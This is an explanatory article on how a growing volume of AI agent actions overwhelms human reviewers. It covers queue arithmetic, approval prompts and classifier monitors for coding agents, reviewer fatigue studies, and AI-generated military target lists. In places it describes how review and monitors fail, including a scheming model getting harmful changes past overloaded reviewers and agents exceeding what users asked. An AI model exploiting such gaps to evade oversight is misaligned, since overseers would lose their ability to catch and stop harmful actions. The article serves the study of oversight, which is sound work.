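# When AI produces more actions than people can review: throughput pressure and the loss of oversight

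## What throughput pressure is and how it could end oversight

Throughput pressure is pressure on an organisation to approve or release actions faster than its people can properly examine them, because the number of actions has grown. It has become a concern in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) with the spread of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Agents can write code, sort security alerts or draft decisions faster than any human team, but many organisations that run them still rely on a person to approve the results. This works only if reviewers have enough time. If they do not, the organisation may still require approval but spend less time on each review, until approval no longer protects anyone and the staff who could have restored proper review have left or lost practice.

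Naito (2026) observes in *Flow-by-Flow* that human oversight mandates such as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act specify what reviewers must do, but not how review capacity should keep pace with the volume of AI actions.

### Terms

A candidate action is anything an AI system proposes or prepares that someone could check before it takes effect, such as a military target, a code change or a verdict on a security alert. Oversight capacity is the number of candidate actions that the available reviewers can examine in a given time at a stated standard of care. The standard matters because a reviewer who gave each case one minute instead of six would otherwise appear to have six times the capacity.

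Utilisation is the review work that arrives in a period divided by the work the reviewers can do in that period. Counting cases alone can mislead. Naito contrasts a patent application of three claims and ten pages with one of fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references. If an office receives as many applications as last year but each is longer, its utilisation is higher.

Oversight is effective when the reviewer has the time, information and authority to find a bad action and stop it. It is nominal when the organisation records a review that would rarely find or stop a bad action. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how control over AI could fail, adds that the reviewer needs a means of changing the outcome, since a person with formal authority may still have no working way to halt the process. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls nominal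 oversight "fictional human oversight" and recommends that organisations directly test whether reviewers can find and stop bad actions, instead of noting that a person is present.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes two causes of nominal oversight that have little to do with volume. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. Police in Durham, England, adopted a tool in 2017 that rated suspects' risk of reoffending, and officers frequently followed the rating even though the final decision was theirs. The other is a lack of authority. When the English exams regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied it. Throughput pressure first takes away the reviewer's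 time, but the records in all these cases look the same because each shows an approval with a name on it.

### From rising volume to lost oversight

The threat has six steps.

1. The volume of candidate actions rises.
2. The capacity to review them does not rise with it.
3. The organisation adapts, and each action gets less examination.
4. Bad actions pass without anyone seeing them.
5. The adaptation becomes hard to reverse.
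6. The actions that pass do large harm.

Growth in volume is well documented. Naito collects figures from fields where anyone can submit work. In a set of more than two million preprints (papers posted before peer review), authors produced between 23.7% and 89.3% more papers once they had begun to write with language models. The size of the rise varied with their field and background. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, a jump that the trade press linked to AI-assisted drafting.

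Hiring and training add reviewers at a roughly steady rate, whereas software output can compound. Naito proves that a review load growing by a constant percentage eventually overtakes capacity growing by a constant amount, however large the reviewers' head start. If load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by 2.6 years, and permanently cutting load by 95% delays it by 11.4 years. The growth rates are assumptions, and the model covers institutions that cannot control how much the public sends them. A company that runs its own agents can reduce their output, so if its review falls behind, it has chosen to let that happen, largely for competitive reasons.

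Patent offices provide an example of review under time pressure. According to research that Naito cites, when a promotion reduces the hours an examiner may spend on each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid on average.

Such a decline is hard to notice from inside the organisation. Suppose agents produce 1,000 actions a month, 1% of them bad, and reviewers catch 80% of the bad ones. The organisation finds eight errors and misses two. Volume then triples, and hurried reviewers catch only 30%. The organisation now finds nine errors and misses 21, so the number it finds has barely changed even though it misses about ten times as many. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, calls this condition oversight saturation and notes that it can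 be active long before any failure gets through. The paper's test is to plant known errors among the real cases and count how many the reviewers catch at normal workload.

The longer an organisation goes without real review, the harder it is to restore. People lose skills they do not use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, cites a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of working with AI. Managers also come to set budgets and delivery dates based on the higher output. Actions that people approved without reading remain in place, so an organisation that wants real review again has to check those as well as new ones.

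The final step, large harm, is the least certain. Most unchecked actions are harmless, and the damage from a bad one depends on what the system is allowed to do. The damage can be greater when an action can't be undone, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that rolling back some agent actions may be impossible. Copies of one model also tend to share its faults, so reviewers who miss a mistake once may miss it in thousands of places. Evidence for the whole chain is thin. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, finds that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks.

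All six steps can happen without a deceptive AI, because ordinary errors are enough, even from systems built as well as their developers can manage. But losing human review also removes a check that might have caught a deceptive system. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use, on whether its models could scheme, meaning covertly pursue aims that their developers do not share. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises the argument's reliance on human oversight, partly because the models may produce more output than people can realistically review. If reviewers stop reading that output, a scheming model would need no special skill to get a harmful change past them.

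### The arithmetic of a review queue

Take one reviewer who needs 6 minutes per case on average and so handles 10 an hour. If a case arrived exactly every seven and a half minutes and every review took exactly six, nothing would ever wait. Real cases arrive in clumps and some take far longer than others, so a queue forms even when the reviewer has time to spare overall. In the simplest model that allows for this, the mean time a case spends in the system, waiting and review together, is

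mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals),

with both quantities in cases per hour. Little's law, a general result about queues, then gives the average number of cases in the system: arrivals per hour multiplied by the mean time in hours.

| Arrivals per hour | Utilisation | Mean time in the system | Average cases in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 4 |
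| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours | 99 |
| 12 | 120% | no stable value | grows by 2 an hour |

When arrivals rise from 8 to 9.5 an hour, an increase of about 19%, the delay quadruples. A manager who checks only whether the reviewer is keeping up on average will see little change until the queue is already long.

Above 10 cases an hour, the average time from arrival to decision has no stable value. At 12, the backlog grows by 16 cases in an eight-hour shift unless the reviewer cuts each review to 5 minutes. Five-minute reviews would only match the average inflow, and with random arrivals the queue would still tend to lengthen. To bring the average time back to the 30 minutes that cases took at 8 an hour, the reviewer must get through 14 an hour, at about 4.3 minutes each. The 50% rise in volume would then have reduced the time spent reviewing each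 case by nearly 30%.

The model assumes that cases arrive independently at a constant average rate and that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. It also assumes a single reviewer who takes cases in order and never tires. The queue can grow without limit, and no case is withdrawn. If every review took exactly 6 minutes, the average wait before review at 8 arrivals an hour would fall from 24 minutes to 12. If agents delivered their work in large batches, the wait would rise. Tiredness makes matters worse because, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues, every case sent to a person uses some of that person's limited attention.

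An agent can also outpace a reviewer by working longer hours. A reviewer who can check 10 cases an hour gets through 80 in an eight-hour shift, but an agent that produces only 4 an hour produces 96 a day if it runs around the clock.

### What an overloaded organisation can do

Seven responses are open to an organisation whose utilisation is near or above 100%. Most organisations will combine several.

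| Response | Effect on the queue | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Wait: hold actions until someone reviews them, or slow the agents | Each case keeps its full review | Speed, and part of the gain from using AI |
| Hire more reviewers | Capacity rises after recruitment and training | Money, and months of delay |
| Look less closely | Capacity rises at once, on paper | The chance of finding a bad action |
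| Sample: review a random share | Load falls in proportion | Any power to stop the actions outside the sample |
| Triage: sort by risk and review only the risky actions | Load falls to the risky share | Protection from bad actions that the sorting rates as safe |
| Delegate the checking to machines | Capacity grows with computing power | Human judgement on most actions, and certainty that the checker itself works |
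| Stop reviewing | The queue disappears | The check |

Unlike the other responses, looking less closely doesn't require anyone to decide on it. Hiring requires a budget and triage requires a policy, but a tired reviewer can shorten a review alone, and the records will look the same. If review stops altogether, others can at least see that the check is gone and plan for it.

Sampling measures errors better than it prevents them. If ten actions in a thousand are bad and reviewers examine a random hundred, they have about a two in three chance of seeing at least one bad action, so over several weeks the organisation will learn roughly how often its agents go wrong. But each bad action still has a 90% chance of going unreviewed. That may be acceptable for a typing error on a web page, but much less so for a payment that nobody can reverse.

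Triage reserves human review for the actions that most need it. Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and have people review those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact, or about which the system has low confidence. Sending an action to a person instead of letting it proceed automatically is called escalation. Triage works only if the sorting is right, and the pressure that makes triage necessary also gives managers a reason to classify fewer actions as risky.

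Machine checking usually means using an AI monitor, which reads the actions of other AI systems and blocks or flags some of them. A monitor can keep up with any volume that its owner will pay for. It also flags some harmless actions as dangerous, and people have to deal with these false alarms, so they still have some of the work. Naito is right that a fallible checker itself needs checking, but testing a monitor on a few hundred planted errors takes far less work than reading everything it reads.

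Ending human review can also be reasonable if an AI system makes fewer mistakes than its reviewers, since review may then add little but delay. Naito replies that in fields where a single error can be severe, the number of errors matters more than the rate. A system with half the error rate and ten times the volume makes five times as many errors. This argument is weaker where errors are minor and the extra volume is beneficial.

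### Why waiting is hard to sustain

Waiting is the only response in the table that keeps both the depth of review and the existing staff. It is also the one that most visibly wastes the agents. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, gave the reason in 1967 in an argument about machines with many processors. When one part of a job becomes faster and another does not, the unchanged part sets a ceiling on the gain. If a share *p* of the original time becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

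1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster, which can never exceed 1/(1 − *p*).

Suppose an engineer takes 54 minutes to prepare a change and a colleague takes 6 to review it, so that *p* is 0.9. An agent ten times as fast as the engineer cuts the total from 60 minutes to 11.4, a gain of about 5.3 times. An agent that works instantly cuts it to 6 minutes, a tenfold gain, which is the most that improving the agent can achieve. The same limit holds when agents and reviewers work at the same time, because one reviewer can release only 10 changes an hour, however many the agents prepare. Review is then a binding constraint, meaning that the organisation's output can grow only if someone raises the limit on review.

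Earlier industries went through the same sequence. *The Final Bottleneck*, an essay on software development, describes how faster weaving in the British textile trade caused a shortage of yarn, and faster spinning then caused a shortage of fibre. Each time, people tried to speed up the step that had become slowest. In software that step is now review, and the essay cites OpenClaw, an open-source agent project with more than 2,500 proposed changes waiting. The usual remedy of speeding up the slowest step does damage here, because people who review faster often review less thoroughly.

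Competition adds to the temptation to drop review. An organisation that waits for its reviewers can act only as fast as they can review, even if it pays for faster agents. A rival that drops review gets its agents' full output at once, while any harm comes later, perhaps to somebody else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) predicts that firms that keep strict human oversight will fall behind those that hand over control, possibly until they can no longer compete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that deployers may face pressure to cut back safeguards that are costly or slow to develop. These arguments are based on incentives, with little measurement to support them so far, and other incentives favour keeping review. A firm that releases a disastrous product can lose customers or be sued, and *The Final Bottleneck* predicts that society will insist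 that somebody take responsibility for what software teams release.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, goes further and calls it incoherent to promise both time savings from general-purpose AI and real human judgement on the same work, because proper review takes the time and expertise the technology was supposed to free. This is too strong as a general rule. In the example above, full review of every change still allows a tenfold gain, because checking takes only 6 of the original 60 minutes. The objection holds where checking means redoing the work, as in the case that concerns the paper. When a system takes over an analyst's reasoning, a reviewer has no quicker way to check it than to repeat the analysis.

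### Bainbridge and the human monitor

The difficulty of supervising automation predates AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants and flight decks where computers had taken over routine control and a person stayed on to watch. Designers tended to regard the operator as unreliable, automated whatever they could, and left the operator an arbitrary set of remaining tasks, including noticing when the automation failed.

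Experiments on vigilance have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log did not solve this problem, since people can copy figures down without taking them in.

Speed was a separate obstacle, because a person cannot check in real time that a computer is following its rules if it decides faster and weighs more factors than the person can. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable, although the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." The paper also describes an early version of the choice to wait: if a person had to follow the decisions in detail, the computer would have to make them by methods and at a rate the person could follow, even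 if that made it less efficient.

The paper also explains why lost oversight is slow to return. Skills fade without use, and the first people to watch an automated plant had learned theirs by running it by hand, which their successors would not have done. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift. Reid and colleagues recommend a similar practice for AI agents, with a share of decisions reserved for people to make.

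The reviewer of AI agents has too much to look at, unlike the operator of 1983, who had too little. But bad actions are usually rare, so a reviewer who has approved two hundred sound code changes is, like the operator, watching for something that almost never happens, and has to do it quickly.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the argument directly to agents. Users must oversee an agent while finishing a task of their own, and its plans, tool calls and intermediate results arrive faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. They argue that long use of AI also wears down the critical thinking that oversight needs, so overseeing AI makes people worse at it. This is a position paper, and much of its support comes from older forms of automation and from chatbots. They describe the evidence on agents as still emerging.

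### Gradual loss of control

Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process across a whole society. They argue that economies and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human work and thought. As AI replaces that work, the dependence weakens, and people lose influence without any system trying to seize it. Closely supervising the AI workforce may not help, they argue, because its work will be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. They also expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills they believe AI will soon replace, which would remove the expertise needed to take back control. Kulveit and colleagues consider the eventual loss of influence effectively irreversible.

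The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this kind of outcome passive loss of control. People delegate important decisions to AI systems whose decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or they stop overseeing the systems because they trust them and nothing requires them to check. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. *The Oversight Game* (2025), a mathematical model of when an agent should defer to a person, addresses the passive kind and lists decisions too numerous to oversee among its causes. Throughput pressure is one way that passive loss of control can happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* devotes its chapter on loss of control to the active kind and distinguishes the passive kind in a footnote. Elsewhere, however, it says that having a human in the loop is often impractical, because some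 decisions happen too quickly and people trust the system too much.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes two of the gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for sharing an assumption that AI will go on progressing without interruption. A forecast about the whole of society may well need that assumption, but a single review team can be overloaded without any further progress in AI, because running more copies of an existing agent is enough to raise arrivals from 8 an hour to 12.

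## Approval prompts for coding agents and the reviewer under load

To finish a task, a coding agent may run commands, read and delete files, install software and contact outside services, as well as write code. These actions can do damage that doesn't show in the finished code, such as when a command deletes data or the agent opens a file of passwords. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats approving an agent's actions as a separate check from reviewing its code.

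### How an approval gate works

An approval gate is software that can hold an agent's action until a person approves it. When the agent proposes a command, a fixed rule or an AI model scores its risk. If the score is below a threshold, the command runs immediately. Otherwise the agent pauses, and a permission prompt shows the command to a person, who approves or refuses it. If the person refuses, the agent looks for another way to do the task or asks for instructions.

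A low threshold sends the person many prompts, most of them false alarms, but raising it to reduce the prompts lets some dangerous commands run without anyone seeing them. The strictest gates ask about almost everything. According to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code originally asked by default before every file write and every shell command (a text instruction to the computer's operating system).

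### What Claude Code users approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of approval prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate alone proves little, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different one, so the gap between that 39% and the 3% rejection rate for prompts is a poor measure of how carefully they review.

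The settings users choose are stronger evidence that they find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

Anthropic also ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

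These testers had no code of their own at risk, so they were probably less careful than an engineer working on a live system. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have already been the fastest clickers, which could explain some of the drop. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% on clearly dangerous commands is very low for a check meant to stop them.

Anthropic responded by automating most approvals. Its auto mode, introduced in March 2026, lets the agent read files and edit code inside the project without any check. A classifier, which is an AI model, allows or blocks each of the remaining actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations cannot influence its decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back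 to a person.

In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 dangerous ones that agents had attempted in real sessions. The company wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand. It still made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions from 14 August, while advising users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Productivity was a motive alongside safety. Anthropic reports that auto mode users ship about 25% more code changes and that long tasks run with fewer interruptions.

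### A model of a reviewer who tires

*Oversight Has a Capacity*, by the independent researcher Emre Turan, describes a simulation in which asking people to review more actions can make an approval gate less safe. An organisation might ask for more reviews to make its gate safer if people approve almost everything.

Turan wrote 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them deliberately hard to judge, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Some of the safe actions look alarming, such as deleting a folder of software packages that the agent can download again. Some of the dangerous ones have a purpose that is hard to see, such as an encoded deletion command. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and an AI model gave the rest a risk score from 0 to 100. Turan then set a penalty for each outcome.

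| Label | Cost if the action runs unasked | Cost if a person is asked |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

Missing one action of the worst kind carried a penalty of 50, more than the total of 42 for false alarms on every safe action in the set. The risk scores also separated dangerous actions from safe ones poorly, so to catch every dangerous action, the gate had to require approval for nearly every safe one. The policy with the lowest total penalty was therefore to send almost everything to a person.

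But the cost table treats the person as infallible. In the second part of the work Turan replaces that with a reviewer whose reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, falls as reviews pile up:

r(*l*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *l* − *C*))

Here *l* is the number of reviews so far and *C* is the number the reviewer can do before tiring. (*C* is a count, whereas oversight capacity is a rate.) If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls to 80% at the 35th review, 50% at the 50th and 20% at the 65th, and stays at 20% after that.

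A dangerous action can now get through because the gate doesn't escalate it or because a tired reviewer approves it. Escalating more actions makes the first failure less common but the second more common.

| *C* | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the gate escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
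| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When *C* is 25, escalating every action lets 57% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating only the riskiest 64% lets 42% through. A reviewer who sees all 125 actions reviews about the last 60 at the lowest reliability. The table also suggests that adding reviewers can help more than tuning the gate. When *C* is 50, escalating everything lets 39% of the dangerous actions through, which is fewer than under the best setting when *C* is 25.

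No human reviewers took part, and Turan acknowledges that the fatigue is an assumption. Its rate is a guess, and the finding that more review can make a system less safe follows from this assumed fatigue. The formula also leaves out recovery during breaks. Three AI personas, told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance, stood in for human annotators to show how far judgements of risk can differ. The pragmatic persona called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Overall agreement among the three personas was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results in the table use Turan's own labels.

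Anyone who wants a harmful action approved could also raise the volume deliberately.

### What experiments on people show

In Turan's formula, a fresh reviewer catches everything, and reliability falls as reviews accumulate. Anthropic's test contradicts the first claim and gives some support to the second. Its testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. If they had kept up that rate, they would have caught about 179 of the 1,053 commands instead of 143, so tiredness can explain only a small part of the misses.

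The rarity of dangerous commands may explain more. Psychologists who study visual search, for example in baggage screening, have long known that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Vigilance also fades over time, as Bainbridge noted of plant operators. Anthropic's test cannot separate these effects, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. A tester who saw it after 50 harmless prompts was more tired than one who saw it after five, and also had more reason to expect another harmless prompt. A break helps a tired reviewer, but it does little for one who has come to expect harmless prompts. That reviewer may need planted test commands, with feedback on the ones they miss.

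Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people who saw bad actions far more often. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including reading private messages and buying a $25 lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. That is over four times the rate of Anthropic's testers, as would be expected if people miss more bad actions when they are rare. But the people and tasks also differed, and Yan described each action in plain language. Some approvals of the seven were also hard to call mistakes. For example, 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers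 would welcome.

Yan's other two groups saw fewer prompts. In one, an AI model approved eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven. In the other group, participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They saw 10.9 prompts on average, and the share of excessive actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that had to review every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when the assistant asked about an action that went too far, they approved it two times in three.

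Cutting prompts by about 40% did not make people review more carefully. But the whole study took about 11 minutes, which is too short to test fatigue. Fewer prompts might still help someone who would otherwise face hundreds a day.

Automation bias can appear without overload. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

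Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had usually checked something themselves, but often the wrong thing. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but testing one charge with an equal refund would. Many participants reran examples or asked the agent to check its own work. The planted defects varied widely in difficulty, with success ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall 39% is a poor guide to code in general. Participants were also reviewing finished code, which allows more time for thought than a permission prompt does.

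In the same experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If that held more widely, a single success would be enough to relax a reviewer, but the second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. The share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, whereas simple fatigue would have lowered it. The gain may come partly from practice and partly from the feedback.

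None of these experiments gave reviewers a deadline, so they don't show how much time pressure worsens review. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not, but the longer time includes making the repair. In earlier interviews by the same researchers, one of 12 regular AI users said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless." The finding described earlier, that patent examiners search less when they have fewer hours per application, is still better evidence about time pressure than anything available for coding agents.

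### How developers oversee agents in practice

In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code their agents produced. The survey listed seven kinds of agent action, and 64% of the developers said they often approved at least one kind without looking closely. This was most common for access to the internet or connected tools (36%) and least common for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%).

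Developers who reviewed code carefully were hardly more careful about approving actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have mattered because heavy users may hear of more incidents and face more prompts.

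All of this is self-reported. The researchers recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey platform and did not aim for a representative sample. They found that developers who inspect diffs, which show exactly which lines an agent has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to live systems without close review. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, whereas an ordinary prompt may show little beyond the command itself.

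Approval prompts are only one part of overseeing a coding agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, which draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers, identifies four kinds of oversight. Developers set limits before the agent starts, plan the task with it, watch it run and review the result. The first two can prevent a bad action before a prompt appears. But the developers also took shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people reviewed code that passed its tests but contained hidden defects, and they missed most of them.

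Experienced users seem to move away from approving each step. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a news report on Anthropic's usage data, they let the agent proceed automatically more often than new users do, but also interrupt it more often. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a project on adjustable autonomy for coding agents, 11 of 21 experienced users preferred check-ins at key milestones.

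Watching and interrupting could be a better use of attention than clicking through prompts, but it is less clear whether it also makes agents safer. The developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues stepped in mainly to keep the agent on task. Of these developers, 65% cited a misunderstood task as a reason for intervening, and only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. Risky commands may be less common than misunderstood tasks, but a developer who watches for wasted work can easily overlook a dangerous command that gets the job done.

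Supervising agents is also hard work. Half of the developers surveyed said both that agents reduced their workload and that at least five of ten supervision tasks were very or extremely demanding. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), an experiment on reading code, found that AI assistance increased programmers' workload at every level of experience, apparently because they had to manage the AI as well as understand the code. Managing an agent therefore takes up some of the time it saves on writing code, which leaves less for checking its work.

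### Whether agents erode the skills of their overseers

The experiments described so far cover minutes or hours, whereas the loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues warn of would take months or years. They argue that judging an agent's work takes knowledge of the task, and that people who leave the task to an agent lose that knowledge or never acquire it. Those people then have little to rely on except surface signs of quality, such as fluent writing or citations.

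*Looks Fine to Me* supports the first step. The six beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced ones 57%. The groups are small, but the pattern is what one would expect if skill matters. The experiment does not support the second step, since participants with more experience of coding agents did neither better nor worse. This is only weak evidence against it, because a single session cannot show whether someone used to be a better programmer. One user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described their own coding skills as "getting rusty". Firmer evidence would require following the same developers over time, as in the clinical study of doctors who became worse at finding tumours unaided.

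Some developers are already trying to protect their skills. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% said they chose to work without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or to practise. An employer who sets deadlines based on the agents' speed takes away some of their freedom to make that choice.

Mitchell and colleagues want the companies that build and deploy agents to share the burden. Developers would add deliberate pauses and displays that help a returning user understand what the agent has been doing. Employers would rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and give them work that preserves their skills. These measures slow the work, so an organisation under throughput pressure has a reason to skip them. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback, so if careless approvals enter the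 training data, future agents could learn to repeat the mistakes that reviewers missed.

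## Military targeting with AI-generated target lists

In military targeting, AI proposes strikes on people, vehicles or buildings, and a mistaken strike can't be undone. Israel used AI to lengthen its target lists in the Gaza war that began in 2023, and the United States did the same against Iran in 2026. Both governments keep most details secret. The public evidence comes from unnamed officers, official statements, exercises and journalists, so it is weaker than the evidence on coding agents, even though the stakes are far higher.

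### From detection to strike

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how US soldiers practise targeting. They find possible targets, identify and locate them, narrow them down to those they may lawfully attack, rank them and assign each to a unit to fire on. Nominating a target means formally proposing it for attack. A collateral-damage review estimates the civilian deaths and destruction that a strike would cause.

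The table follows Probasco's account of the Maven Smart System, the main US targeting software, and a later account from a Washington think tank, CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

| Step | What software speeds up | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marking possible targets in drone and satellite images | An analyst confirms or rejects the label |
| Nomination | Gathering the evidence from many sources on one map | An officer decides that the object is worth attacking |
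| Legal and collateral-damage review | Showing where civilians and friendly forces are | Lawyers and officers judge whether the attack is lawful and the expected civilian harm excessive |
| Approval | Passing the request up the chain of command | A commander authorises or refuses the strike |
| Strike | Ranking the available weapons by distance, time and fuel | An operator orders the strike and watches its effects |

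A faster targeting process is not by itself a sign of careless review, because most of the time saved comes from work done before anyone has to exercise judgement. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. Drew Cukor, the founding director of the programme behind Maven, said in 2026 that staff used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If that rough figure is right, software that did all the collecting would let the same analysts handle about 33 times as many targets without spending less time analysing each one.

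Lawyers and commanders later in the targeting process gain much less from AI than analysts do, because more of their work is judgement. If analysts nominate 33 times as many targets and the legal staff stays the same size, each lawyer has 33 times as many cases to assess.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's Gospel system (Habsora in Hebrew) marks buildings and other facilities as possible targets. In 2023, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that Gospel generated targets "almost automatically", and a former intelligence officer described it as "a mass assassination factory", according to The Conversation. The Conversation also puts the output of Israel's targeting AI at 100 bombing targets a day.

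Lavender, a system that marks people, became public in April 2024 through an investigation for +972 based on interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers (Abraham, 2024). The Guardian published the same officers' accounts at the same time, so its report is not independent confirmation. According to Fortune's summary (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics of a militant they matched. People with high scores became potential targets, and the list reportedly held as many as 37,000 names at one point. A third system, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a marked person returned home, often to their family.

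One officer told Abraham of spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. The army did not require officers to find out why Lavender had chosen someone or to look at the underlying intelligence, according to the extract in Longreads (2024). Another officer, quoted by Common Dreams, said that officers at first checked that the machine had not made a mistake, but later relied on it and confirmed only that the target was a man.

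Abraham reports that the army approved this way of working after officers checked a few hundred of Lavender's choices by hand and found about 90% of them correct. The army could use this sample to estimate how often Lavender was wrong, but not to identify everyone it had wrongly listed. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target was male would have caught few of these mistakes, because male civil defence workers would also pass. More time would have helped only if officers had used it to examine the intelligence behind the score.

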